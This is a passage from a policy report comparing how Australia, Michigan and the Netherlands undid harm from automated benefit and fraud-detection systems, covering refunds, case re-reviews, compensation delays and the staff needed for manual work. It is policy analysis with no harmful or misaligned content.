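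In October 2022, almost three years after the halt, a new government closed the remaining 197,000 or so reviews without raising any debts. About 124,000 people had known they were under review, but the agency had never told the other 73,000. The social services minister, Amanda Rishworth, gave these figures in a radio interview (Department of Social Services, *197,000 Australians will have their Robodebt reviews dropped*).

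Some of the 197,000 had probably been overpaid. The Goulburn Post, a regional newspaper, reported the official reasons for not pursuing the overpayments. Getting the evidence would have burdened past and current employers. Ray Griggs, the head of the department, thought that pursuing the debts could damage public confidence in the system, and that even calculating whether it would save money would cost too much. The opposition's spokesman, Sukkar (2022), in *Scrapping reviews a slap in the face to hardworking Australian taxpayers*, accused the government of refusing to investigate overpayments and, in some cases, fraud. He was right that the government was giving up real claims, but without an estimate of their value, neither side could show whether collecting them would have been worth the cost.

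### Michigan decides the cases again

Michigan first re-reviewed the findings that MiDAS had issued without human involvement. Associated Press (2017) reported the first results, which the state produced after US congressman Sander Levin asked for an inquiry. Staff had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings they reviewed, an error rate of 93 per cent. The agency had repaid about US$5.4 million to 2,571 people. Levin called for a review of every remaining case, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

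The agency agreed the following month. It extended the review to findings that the software had started and staff had then worked on (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). In the federal settlement of February 2017, the agency also agreed to keep delaying collection while a claimant's appeal against a fraud finding was pending.

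In each case, reviewers asked whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, published the final count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The count covers 62,784 findings against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. The review excluded another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

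| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-only, first batch (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer-only, all | 40,195 | 85% |
| With staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| With staff involvement, all | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93 and 85 per cent figures are compatible. The first batch appears to be part of the 40,195. If so, staff reversed about three-quarters of the computer-only findings they reviewed afterwards. The first batch was therefore not typical, and 93 per cent is too high for MiDAS as a whole.

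Press accounts have also used the 85 per cent figure too broadly. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applied it to all 62,784 findings, which would mean about 53,000 reversals. The actual number was 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

All these rates come from an agency reviewing its own work, but an outside check points the same way. The state's Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had affirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, and had reversed, modified, dismissed or sent back the rest (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). The other 92 per cent can't be read as the share of all accused claimants who were innocent, because people with a good case are more likely to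 appeal and a judge who sends a case back has not decided it. But judges affirmed the agency's decisions more often, 21 per cent of the time, in appeals that did not involve fraud.

### What a reversal meant

A reversal cancelled the fraud finding but did not establish that the claimant had owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. For those people, the errors were the fraud accusation and the penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

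The agency's earlier figures cast doubt on that claim for many of the cases that staff had worked on. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group. In 72 per cent, the original finding had relied on averaging a claimant's wages over a quarter, as claimants had alleged in court. A claimant who lost her job halfway through a quarter therefore appeared to have worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, and reviewers now reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often did not do.

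Without weekly wage figures, nobody could tell whether such a claimant had been overpaid. The agency confirmed that there had been no overpayment in only 5 per cent of these reversals, but it had not established one in the averaged cases either. In another 15 per cent, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file.

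Most reversals did not lead to a payment, often because the agency had never collected any of the penalty. In the same group, it owed a refund in 13 per cent of reversed cases. Refunds across the whole review came to US$20.8 million. MIRS News Service reported that part of this came from the state's fund of penalties and interest, which had grown from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years. Democrats in the state legislature complained that the agency had not explained how it reached the total, and that the total left out late fees and court costs families had paid.

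Two months after the review ended, WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) reported that the agency was still contesting the cases of people who had missed its notices and asked too late to have their cases reopened.

### Did human involvement halve the error rate?

Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the computer-only findings and 44 per cent of those in which staff had taken part. These figures cannot establish whether staff involvement reduced errors, because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. In the cases with staff involvement, the agency had also been in contact with the claimant, whereas many computer-only findings arose because a claimant had not answered a questionnaire, perhaps without ever seeing it. A claimant who answers gives the agency more information, whoever then decides. The two groups could therefore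 have had very different error rates even if staff had simply approved every recommendation the software made.

The quality of the data may also have differed. Government Technology reported that judges' decisions and internal records pointed to problems in moving old claims data from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. An officer who spoke to the claimant could have noticed that something was missing.

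By May 2017 the agency had re-reviewed 14,454 findings that had involved staff. It reversed about 34 per cent of them because they rested on averaged wages and about 13 per cent for all other reasons combined. Most of the errors in this group therefore came from a rule that both staff and the software had applied. An officer who follows a bad rule will usually reach the same bad result as a computer, so adding more officers in 2013 would have done little to prevent these errors. Officers could have asked claimants for missing information, which probably did some good, but the size of that benefit is unknown. The 44 per cent figure is better evidence that having a person somewhere in the process did not make a fraud finding reliable.

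### Income apportionment: changing the law instead

Australia had another large set of unlawful calculations, which Robodebt had overshadowed. When a payslip covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked, staff spread the pay across both, a method called income apportionment. The law allowed them to spread income only within a fortnight. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the method started from a real payslip and usually moved income by only a week or two, but it could still produce the wrong benefit amount.

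Suppose a woman's benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. Her payslip for A$800 covers the last week of one fortnight and the first week of the next. Apportionment puts A$400 in each fortnight and cuts her benefit by A$150 in each, or A$300 in total. If she did all the work in the first week, the whole A$800 belongs to the first fortnight and the correct cut is A$390, so she has received A$90 too much. If the payslip for that same work is A$2,400, apportionment wipes out her benefit in both fortnights when she should have lost it in only one, so she has received A$600 too little.

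Apportionment continued from at least 2003 until the law changed on 7 December 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Accountability in Action* (2023) found that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services had known of the problem since October 2020. Three years later, they could not say how many people it had affected or by how much, and had not settled how to recalculate an old case lawfully. Services Australia had paused about 20,000 reviews and requests for explanations, and had identified about 87,000 other files that might lead to debts. Prosecutors had told the agency of two people still subject to custodial sentences after convictions in cases involving apportionment.

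The Ombudsman suggested that the agencies consider waiving debts on a large scale, because recalculating more than 100,000 of them would take a great deal of work and many payroll records no longer existed. It warned that a waiver cancels what people still owe, so it would not help those who had already repaid an unlawful debt or had received too little benefit.

The government eventually turned to retrospective legislation to make the old calculations lawful, combined with a payment scheme for people affected. In the Robodebt refund of 2020, by contrast, it had cancelled decisions because they did not comply with the law.

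### Speed, accuracy and fairness

| | Blanket refund (Robodebt) | Re-review (Michigan) | Retrospective law (income apportionment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff must establish in each case | Whether the debt used averaging | Whether the claimant was overpaid and intended fraud | Only whether the person qualifies for a payment |
| Time taken | 86% complete within 10 months of the halt | 2 years from the halt | Still no strategy 3 years after discovery |
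| Who bears the remaining errors | Mostly taxpayers | Claimants whose findings staff wrongly upheld | People who lost more than the scheme pays |

The Australian refund was by far the fastest. Staff classified roughly 750,000 debts in about six months, while Michigan took until August 2017 to re-review fewer than 63,000 findings. The agencies had different numbers of staff, but the Australians also had an easier question to answer. The "blanket" refund was still not fully automatic, because the database had no single marker showing whether a debt used averaged income. Such a marker would have saved most of the six months. A retrospective law can take effect for everyone on one day, but it helps no one during the years the government spends deciding whether to pass it.

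Re-review should be the most accurate method, and it probably was where evidence survived. In Michigan, missing wage records often prevented reviewers from finding out what had happened, so they put the burden of proof on the agency and overturned a finding if the employer did not supply weekly wages. For those cases, re-review worked much like a blanket cancellation but took longer. A retrospective law does not correct anyone's figures. The person in the example who received A$600 too little would get that sum only if the payment scheme happened to match her loss.

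Whether a remedy is fair depends on which people are compared. The Robodebt refund treated everyone with an averaged debt alike, but favoured them over people who had sent in their payslips. Re-review is meant to give each person what the law entitles them to, but it makes innocent people wait while officials check the guilty. The best defence of the retrospective law is that apportionment erred in both directions, so a full recalculation would have left some people owing more. But the government broke its own rules for at least 17 years and then excused itself, which benefit recipients cannot do when they break the rules.

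## Why has the Dutch review of cases taken so long?

To cancel a Robodebt, Australian staff only had to find out how the agency had calculated it. The Dutch government, by contrast, promised to explain to parents what the tax office had done to them in each year they received childcare allowance, compensate them for it, and pay for any other losses that resulted. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the UHT had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. It had finished nearly all the integral assessments, but thousands of objections and most claims for additional damage were still open.

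### One parent's file

Suppose the mother in the earlier example, whose family had to repay €10,000 because of a €500 shortfall, applied for compensation in June 2021. The Dutch finance ministry's 22nd progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), describes most of the steps she would then face.

The UHT started with a quick test, intended to get a minimum payment of €30,000 early to parents whose cases were clear. Parents who passed could take the money and end the process there, as 3,337 did. A negative result meant only that the UHT had not yet established that the applicant was a victim, and her file went on to the integral assessment.

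Negative results from the first test were often wrong. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to members of the lower house, reports that the UHT later recognised 14,805 parents who had failed the first test, about a third of all recognised victims. The ministry explains that the integral assessment allows more time and information. When members asked how reliable the first test was, given this number, the government only repeated the number.

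Another 5,286 people withdrew after a negative first test. Of the roughly 34,500 who carried on, about 43 per cent turned out to be victims. Those who withdrew probably had weaker cases on average, but some very likely gave up money they were owed.

For the integral assessment, the mother got a personal case handler, who searched the tax office's systems for what had happened in each year and wrote down the mother's own account. The UHT could then find that the tax office had been biased against her, had applied the rules too harshly, or had wrongly accused her of intent or gross negligence. If the UHT planned to reject any of the years a parent had asked about, an independent committee checked the decision. The committee had completed 34,510 checks by the end of 2025. In that year, it disagreed with the UHT in just over 3 per cent of cases.

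| December | Applications so far | Integral assessments finished or waived |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 |
| 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 |
| 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 |
| 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 |
| 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 |

About 42,000 people had applied by late June 2021, and the UHT took until April 2024 to complete that many assessments. If it had worked strictly in order of application, the mother would have waited almost three years.

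Suppose she then objected because the UHT had overlooked a year. An advisory committee, the BAC, gives an opinion on many objections before the UHT decides. When a committee advises, the law allows 12 weeks for a decision, plus one six-week extension. In 2024 the BAC alone took an average of 28 weeks from receiving a complete file, and in late 2025 it still took 21.

The UHT closed about 5,600 objections in 2025 but received about 5,700 new ones, and 8,703 were open at the end of the year. At that pace, a new objection would wait about a year and a half.

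Parents won at least partly in 37 per cent of the decisions on objections, usually because the UHT corrected a calculation or assessed a year it had not looked at before. But only 92 people whom the integral assessment had rejected gained recognition by objecting. Appeals to a judge succeeded less often. Judges upheld 69 of the 1,110 appeals that had ended by December 2025. About half of the 1,110 ended without a ruling on the merits, many because the parent withdrew.

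Once her integral assessment was final, the mother had six months to claim for additional damage, such as a lost job or home. She could go to Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, or use MijnHerstel, the government's online service. At SGH, parents tell their story, and staff turn it into a statement of facts and a damage calculation. According to SGH's *Voortgangsmonitor* (2026), parents, children and young people developed this method. At MijnHerstel, parents enter their losses themselves. Both routes are meant to end in a settlement agreement with the state.

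MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Claims also wait 180 days before SGH takes them up, according to Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), which cite the newspaper *Trouw*. If the mother chose SGH in early 2026, she would get an offer that autumn, more than five years after she applied.

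### Rebuilding old files

The UHT had to reconstruct events that were sometimes more than 15 years old. The government set its policy for this in 2020, after finding that officials who handled files manually had kept no central record of letters and replies. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's March 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, officials then assumed that the records of automated mailings were incomplete too, because they could find copies only of letters sent from 2017 onwards. The tax office had often cut an allowance to zero because a parent had supposedly not replied to a letter. If the parent told the UHT that the letter had never arrived, and the UHT could not find a copy, it accepted the parent's account.

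The conversation with the parent was therefore a main source of evidence, and the UHT could not skip it to save time. At the end of 2025, the UHT was still trying to reach some of the last 360 or so applicants, and did not always have their addresses.

In the summer of 2024, the UHT learned that there was after all a register of letters sent and replies received, which the benefits office was still using in its ordinary work. By the end of August, the UHT had already finished about 50,000 integral assessments. The government had its auditors examine the register, and in February 2026 the ministry reported that they had found it reliable. The ministry uses the register in objections and court cases but has refused to reopen completed assessments.

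Parents also have a right to see their files, which range from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. Staff had to black out other people's personal data before releasing a file. They redacted 13,547 files in 2025, and delivering one took 91 days on average. In early 2026 the average fell to 45 days, after the UHT added staff, cut back on checks and bought new software.

The UHT had made this harder by initially offering a "personal file" with nearly every document about all of a person's benefits. It produced very few of these files, and most requests remained in a queue. When staff later contacted 2,376 of the people waiting, 1,207 no longer wanted any information. By March 2026 the ministry said that file delivery no longer held up cases, so redaction explains the delays of earlier years better than those of late 2026.

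### Claims with no natural limit

The integral assessment sets compensation by formula, but a claim for additional damage can cover almost anything that later went wrong in a parent's life. If a woman lost her job two years after the tax office demanded repayment, someone has to decide whether the demand caused the loss and how long she would otherwise have kept the job.

The CWS, a committee for actual damage, used to advise on each of these claims. In 2025 it gave about 550 opinions, while some 9,000 parents were waiting. At that pace, clearing the queue would take about 16 years. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a second letter to parliament, estimated 10 to 20 years. A speaker in a parliamentary debate published by 1848.nl cited a Council of State estimate of 18 years, which excluded the objections and appeals that would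 follow.

SGH and MijnHerstel now use fixed sums for each type of loss. Parents must show that an event plausibly happened, but they don't need strict proof, and the scheme normally presumes that the benefits affair caused it. This presumption does not automatically cover parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years. They can still qualify if, for example, they were living at or below the subsistence minimum.

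Parents with larger losses can instead ask for an individual calculation, through a portal the government opened on 30 June 2026. They must then show the cause and amount of the damage. According to the March letter, a parent who chooses this calculation over a fixed offer can't go back to the offer and may end up with less.

### Suing over the delay

Dutch law lets people take action against an agency that misses a deadline for a decision. A parent first sends a notice of default, after which the agency may owe her a penalty. If it still doesn't decide, she can ask a court to set a new deadline, with a further penalty for missing it.

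By the end of 2025, parents had sent the UHT 52,163 notices, and it had paid more than €59 million in penalties. Courts had set it 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them, almost four in five. By late 2025 it was meeting most court deadlines for integral assessments, but not those for objections or additional damage.

These procedures also took up capacity. The UHT had to decide whether each notice was valid, and by the end of 2025 it had issued 50,524 of these decisions, compared with about 69,000 completed assessments. Parents could also object to a decision on a notice, which created another case. Penalties work when an agency could decide faster but doesn't. The UHT could respond to a court order by moving one parent up the queue, but this didn't shorten the wait for the parents behind her.

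On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalties no longer gave the agency an effective incentive, and it set the penalty in the case before it at nil. Ergin, a member of parliament, objected that penalties are how citizens force the state to decide at all. On 27 July the district court of Midden-Nederland declined to follow the nil penalty, according to a bulletin from the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak, 2026). It reasoned that a penalty could still speed up decisions if the new deadline was not unrealistically short. Neither court could give the UHT the capacity to decide thousands of cases at once.

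### The Van Dam advice

In January 2025 a committee under Chris van Dam, who had chaired the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, advised the government on how to speed up the process. It mainly recommended reducing the routes for additional damage to two, with the same fixed sums for both. The government accepted the advice in March 2025, but parents could not use MijnHerstel until 2 December.

| Measure following the advice | What happened |
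|---|---|
| Two routes with one set of fixed sums | In use since December 2025 |
| Priority for objections about whether someone is a victim | The UHT put about 2,500 objections first |
| No more "personal files" | The UHT began phoning people in the queue in summer 2025 |
| No ministry check of each SGH damage calculation | The ministry stopped these checks in August 2025 and now monitors quality separately |
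| Unredacted files for lawyers | The UHT tried this and dropped it |

The trial with lawyers failed partly because it saved staff little time. They still had to weigh other people's privacy in each file before deciding what to leave visible. Lawyers could not always show the file to their clients, and concluded that the arrangement was not worth it. The UHT also tried having an outside company handle objections, separately from the Van Dam advice. It ended that pilot in September 2025 because computer problems and difficult handovers had cancelled out any gain in speed.

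The reforms also changed the rules yet again. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the junior minister responsible for the recovery. In a March 2026 letter, she acknowledged that repeated changes to the damage routes had led some parents to wait in case a better one came along. She promised the routes would not change again.

The rules changed within four months. In March, parents had to go through SGH or MijnHerstel before they could ask for an individual calculation. By July, after the Council of State's ruling, Palmen was offering them the choice of going directly from MijnHerstel to an individual calculation. She had good reason to respond to the ruling, but a parent who had waited in March in case the rules changed again would have been right to do so.

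### The goal of finishing by the end of 2027

More than 20,000 parents had claimed additional damage by 1 June 2026, and the ministry expected the total to reach about 26,000. Around 3,300 had completed a claim by March. The government had once planned for the foundation SGH to reach 14,000 settlements in 2025, but it reached just over 1,300. The ministry attributed this to fewer parents entering the process than SGH had forecast and to policy changes during the year.

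By September 2026 SGH had the opposite problem. The ministry had hoped that more parents would use MijnHerstel, but four out of five chose SGH. On 18 September, the covering letter to the 23rd progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), described MijnHerstel as gathering speed. The same day, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and, according to Palmen, needed to complete at least 675.

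SGH would get through about 10,000 cases between October 2026 and the end of 2027 if it handled 675 a month, but would need until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. Palmen set up a taskforce to increase capacity and shorten each case. The taskforce may also ask more of parents and their lawyers. About a thousand parents had registered with SGH and then taken no further step, and some lawyers were handling so many files that they were delaying cases.

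The goal may also have become easier to meet. In July Palmen aimed to compensate all parents financially by the end of 2027. The September reports describe the goal as making everyone an offer by then, which parents can refuse. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported on 14 October that the government was still expected to miss the goal. Members of parliament wanted Palmen to sort parents into categories and take the simple cases first. She replied that all of this was already happening.

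Local councils separately help families with matters such as housing and debt. A bill sent to parliament in October would set clearer steps and time limits for this support, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

### The students who got their money back as a group

The Dutch government handled another discriminatory system very differently. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it chose which of them to check for fraud using a risk profile based on their age, type of education and how far they lived from their parents. DUO investigated students with a migration background disproportionately often, and in March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

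That November the education minister, Eppo Bruins, announced that more than 10,000 current and former students would get back the grants and fines that DUO had taken from them after these checks. The government set aside €61 million, about €6,000 per student. It did not first determine who had been living with their parents, so the refund also covered students who had broken the rules. The selection had been unlawful for the whole group, and DUO could look up in its own records whom it had penalised and how much it had taken.

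### Would a blanket refund have worked for parents?

The childcare cases had no single defect of this kind. The tax office had reclaimed allowances for many reasons, some of them ordinary, such as a parent earning more than she had estimated at the start of the year. Refunding every reclaimed allowance would have repaid those parents too. It also would not have compensated families for much of the harm done when officials stopped their allowances without an inquiry.

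Paying every applicant would have been expensive. Giving the €30,000 minimum to the approximately 25,800 whom the UHT had not recognised by the end of 2025 would have cost roughly €775 million. An unconditional offer would also have drawn in more people. Even with a review, people who had no children or had never received the allowance applied, and the UHT has received 277 objections to their rejections.

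But the review was less exact than its length suggests. About 26,500 recognised victims, six in ten, were awarded no more than the €30,000 minimum. For them, the detailed review could settle whether they qualified but did not change the amount. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, an allegation connected with the register of letters. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. The register shows that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not how a parent responded, and a parent might qualify on other grounds.

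Her objection is valid, although limited, and *NRC*'s figure remains unproven. But the ministry can't supply a better one, because the UHT did not look for other signs of bias once it had accepted that a parent was wrongly accused of not replying. To find out how many parents would have qualified anyway, it would have to repeat their integral assessments, which Palmen has ruled out because it would cause more delay and distress. After years of individual review, the government therefore accepted the uncertainty of a blanket payment for an unknown number of parents.

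The best argument for hearing each case is that parents tend to value it. In the third quarter of 2025, they rated the integral assessment 7.1 out of 10 on average, and their case handlers 8.2. Most of those now claiming additional damage prefer SGH, where they can tell their story, even though MijnHerstel is faster and uses the same principles, but some may choose SGH just because they distrust a government website. The objection procedure was less popular, and 41 per cent of parents gave it a failing mark in late 2025.

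The government could have paid refunds first and heard parents' stories afterwards. Parents who lost a whole year's allowance under the all-or-nothing rule were a fairly well-defined group, and the tax office could have recalculated their debts in line with the court's 2019 ruling and refunded the difference. The refunds would not have settled claims for losses such as a job or home, which make up most of the remaining work. The fixed sums now speed up those claims, but parents could not use them in both routes until five years after the government set up the UHT.

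## Who did the manual work after automation stopped?

The Dutch government built a new organisation to review parents' files, and it grew to more than 2,300 full-time posts. Australia took hundreds of compliance officers off other work for a few months, then chose remedies that needed few staff. Michigan gave its review to an unemployment agency that had cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its workforce, around the time it introduced MiDAS.

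### The Netherlands: a workforce for a new job

The Dutch risk model had probably displaced few officials, because it only picked out applications for them to check by hand. The tax office therefore had no department to rebuild when it switched the model off. But the government lacked people to do the integral assessments, a kind of work that nobody had done before. Parents also had good reason not to want the officials who had pursued them to do these assessments.

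The government's answers to the Tweede Kamer give the UHT's staffing, in full-time equivalents, on 31 January of each year. The last column compares this with the number of assessments finished or waived that year, calculated from the totals in the UHT's progress reports.

| Year | Full-time equivalents on 31 January | Integral assessments finished or waived during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 420 | 5,333 (including any from 2020) |
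| 2022 | 1,092 | 15,102 |
| 2023 | 1,460 | 14,476 |
| 2024 | 2,122 | 22,568 |
| 2025 | 2,320 | 11,739 |
| 2026 | 1,562 | |

In 2023 the UHT had about 40 per cent more staff on average than in 2022, but it finished slightly fewer assessments. Recruits had to learn the work, presumably from colleagues who would otherwise have been deciding cases. The UHT was also dealing with more objections and notices of default, which took up some of the added staff time. The staffing figures don't show how much each factor mattered. But output rose by more than half in 2024, while average staffing rose by only about a quarter, as one would expect if many of the 2023 recruits took a year to become productive. Output fell in 2025 because fewer than 12,000 assessments were left to do.

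Staff also left quickly. On average, 3.8 per cent left each month in 2025, or 2.2 per cent after the ministry corrected for the planned wind-down. Even at the lower rate, an organisation that replaced nobody would lose almost a quarter of its staff in a year. Sick leave among the UHT's own employees averaged 8.3 per cent over the twelve months to February 2026, well above the Dutch average of just over 5 per cent.

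By 16 March 2026 the UHT had 1,593 full-time equivalents and 46 vacancies. Only about 33 of these full-time equivalents were personal case handlers, who had guided parents through the integral assessment. The UHT was shrinking this group because the assessments were nearly done, and it was retraining some employees for other tasks. It still had thousands of objections to decide.

Claims for additional damage require different skills again. When MijnHerstel opened, its staff could not properly handle some kinds of loss, especially missed income. The ministry says it has since fixed this. The foundation SGH is short of loss analysts, who calculate what the affair cost each parent. In March 2026 the government estimated that SGH needed about 120 full-time analysts to handle 100 parents a week, and SGH had made agreements with partner organisations to find them.

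That estimate already looks too low. A hundred parents a week is about 430 a month, but by September the junior minister wanted at least 675 a month. At the same ratio of analysts to parents, SGH would need about 187 analysts, unless her taskforce finds a way to spend less time on each case.

### Australia: the officers were still there

The department running Robodebt said it had not dismissed the people who used to investigate about 20,000 files a year, although the scheme's projected savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases. When critics blamed the scheme's errors on staff cuts, Jason McNamara, the manager responsible, told a Senate inquiry that the truth was "very much the opposite in compliance", according to The Canberra Times' *DHS resists calls to restore staff to robo debt program*. He added that the department had no plans to have staff assess these debts by hand again.

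Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated each discrepancy themselves. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), managers under Robodebt told officers to direct recipients to the online system, which the officers struggled to use.

Many of the additional staff were temporary. In 2017 the department planned to take on up to 1,000 workers employed by labour-hire firms to recover debts and enforce compliance. HR Career's *New recruits for robo-debt response* reports that the department called this a "temporary surge" and said it would free public servants for complex cases. The CPSU, the main public service union, later maintained in *APS Capability* that the agency used insecure workers when permanent staff objected that Robodebt was unlawful. The union has an interest in permanent jobs, but its explanation is compatible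 with the department's, and workers on short contracts have less protection if they object.

InnovationAus' *ServicesAus’ tech delivery ‘run down’ by outsourcing* reports 31 contracts with labour-hire and service delivery firms, worth A$1.64 billion, across all of Services Australia, not just Robodebt. The CPSU counted 7,000 permanent jobs lost at the agency since 2013, two years before Robodebt began. Neither figure measures how automation affected the compliance team.

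### What frontline workers told the royal commission

Luke Baker was an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, reconsidering debts that recipients disputed. Before Robodebt, the debt team sent him an explanation of how it had calculated the debt. He told the royal commission that this was missing under the scheme, and that the way the debts arose "seemed bizarre or magical". InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) also reports his evidence that staff received no training in how to review averaged debts. Keeping experienced officers in their jobs therefore did not ensure that they could review debts properly.

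*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) collects anonymous submissions to the commission. One former employee had loved the work but resigned because it now meant harming clients rather than helping them. Another stayed, and described drinking at lunch, constantly calling in sick and no longer questioning decisions that were plainly wrong. A third said managers had told staff to "shut up and just do our job" when they raised concerns about averaging.

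Nobody cross-examined these writers, and people with strong grievances are more likely to write in. But named witnesses gave similar accounts. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink worker, had raised concerns about the scheme inside the department in 2017, and Lisa Newman, a former union official, described high turnover, absenteeism and low morale. Bill Shorten, then the government services minister, recounted their testimony in a column republished by the Department of Social Services as *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. He was using the testimony against his political opponents, though it was public.

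The department would still have listed the employee who stopped questioning decisions as an experienced compliance officer, so a count of lost capacity based on staff records could miss this loss.

### Half the compliance workforce, for a few months

The government still had enough expertise to do the work that followed the halt. In December 2019, officials told a Senate committee that at least 750 people, at least half the compliance workforce, were sorting Robodebts, according to The Canberra Times' *Hundreds of staff on robodebt clean up but few answers*.

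Staff had sorted about 720,000 debts by the end of February 2020. If 750 people did all of this work, each classified about 14 debts every working day. The old manual investigations could not have gone nearly that fast, because officers had to wait for payslips and employers' replies.

The government would have needed a very different workforce to recalculate every averaged debt from real earnings. At the earlier pace of 20,000 files a year, the 525,648 averaged debts would have taken about 26 years, and the 197,000 open reviews it closed in 2022 would have taken almost ten more. Refunding the debts and closing the reviews were legal and political decisions, but they also meant that Australia never had to rebuild its capacity for manual investigation to anything near the scale of the automated scheme.

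### The recruits of 2024

Services Australia hired thousands of people after the royal commission. Ministers linked this hiring to the commission, but most of it had other causes. In InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), Shorten said the government was "putting the ‘human’ back into human services" by creating thousands of permanent positions.

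The Australian government budgeted separately for the Robodebt reforms and for new frontline staff. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* lists A$22.1 million over four years, and A$4.8 million a year after that, to carry out the commission's recommendations. It also lists A$228 million for frontline services in 2023–24 alone, which paid for 3,000 new staff. Those staff answered phones and processed new claims for Centrelink payments and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The governing Australian Labor Party's own account, *Labor delivering faster support for Australian families*, says the backlogs they cleared had developed in the wake of the pandemic. Shorten also blamed staff cuts under earlier governments.

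The recruits did much to reduce the backlog and waiting times. Outstanding claims fell from 1.35 million in early February 2024 to about 460,000 on 21 July, and the average wait for unemployment benefit fell from 22 days to six, according to Government News' *Services Australia says outstanding claims reduced by 66 per cent*.

Hiring began in January 2024, but the agency's chief executive, David Hazlehurst, had warned that training would delay any sizeable reduction in the backlog. AAP's *Centrelink claims backlog slashed after hiring blitz* quotes his estimate of 400,000 to 500,000 outstanding claims by April. Existing employees trained the recruits. The Nightly's *Basics of government* explains that the agency moved recruits on to complex claims only later because these required more preparation. The government then funded 4,030 staff for 2024–25 and 3,530 for 2025–26, part of a A$1.8 billion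 package described in the Department of Social Services' *Services Australia delivers 900,000 claims, reduces call wait times*.

The royal commission's recommendations that most directly concerned human contact were for more face-to-face help for vulnerable recipients and more social workers for both recipients and staff. CPSU's *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report* notes that the government accepted these two only in principle, while accepting 49 others in full.

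### Michigan: a smaller agency meets a pandemic

MiDAS was only one reason for Michigan's job cuts. The federal government funds state unemployment agencies largely according to their workload, and the state's unemployment rate had fallen from about 14 per cent in 2009 to below 9 per cent by the end of 2013, so the agency would have shrunk to some extent with any software. MiDAS allowed the agency to cut staff while accusing many more people of fraud.

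A reduced staff therefore had to re-review nearly 63,000 findings, and finished two years after automation stopped. New claims were falling, which probably helped by freeing staff to work on old files.

Michigan's unemployment agency had no staff to spare in 2020. New claims rose from about 5,000 a week before the pandemic to more than 380,000 in the first week of April. The agency brought in contractors and workers from other departments, but people still spent weeks trying to get through by phone. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that the agency also paid up to US$8.5 billion to fraudsters between March 2020 and September 2021. In 2021 the agency had to ask hundreds of thousands of people to prove their eligibility again, because its application form had listed grounds for eligibility that federal rules did not allow.

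The staff cuts of 2013 can explain only a small part of Michigan's delays and fraud. Claims had risen more than seventyfold, and 400 additional employees could not have absorbed that increase. States that had never used MiDAS also had long delays and heavy fraud, partly because Congress had created a new benefit that initially let people certify their own eligibility. A more plausible effect of the cuts is that they left fewer experienced people to train new staff.

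### Indiana: the caseworkers had changed employer

Indiana is a better test of whether an agency can return decisions to human staff, because it tried to do so for its main welfare programmes. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth more than US$1 billion with a group of companies led by IBM. The companies were to modernise the application process for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and cash assistance. About 1,500 state employees moved to one of them, Affiliated Computer Services (ACS).

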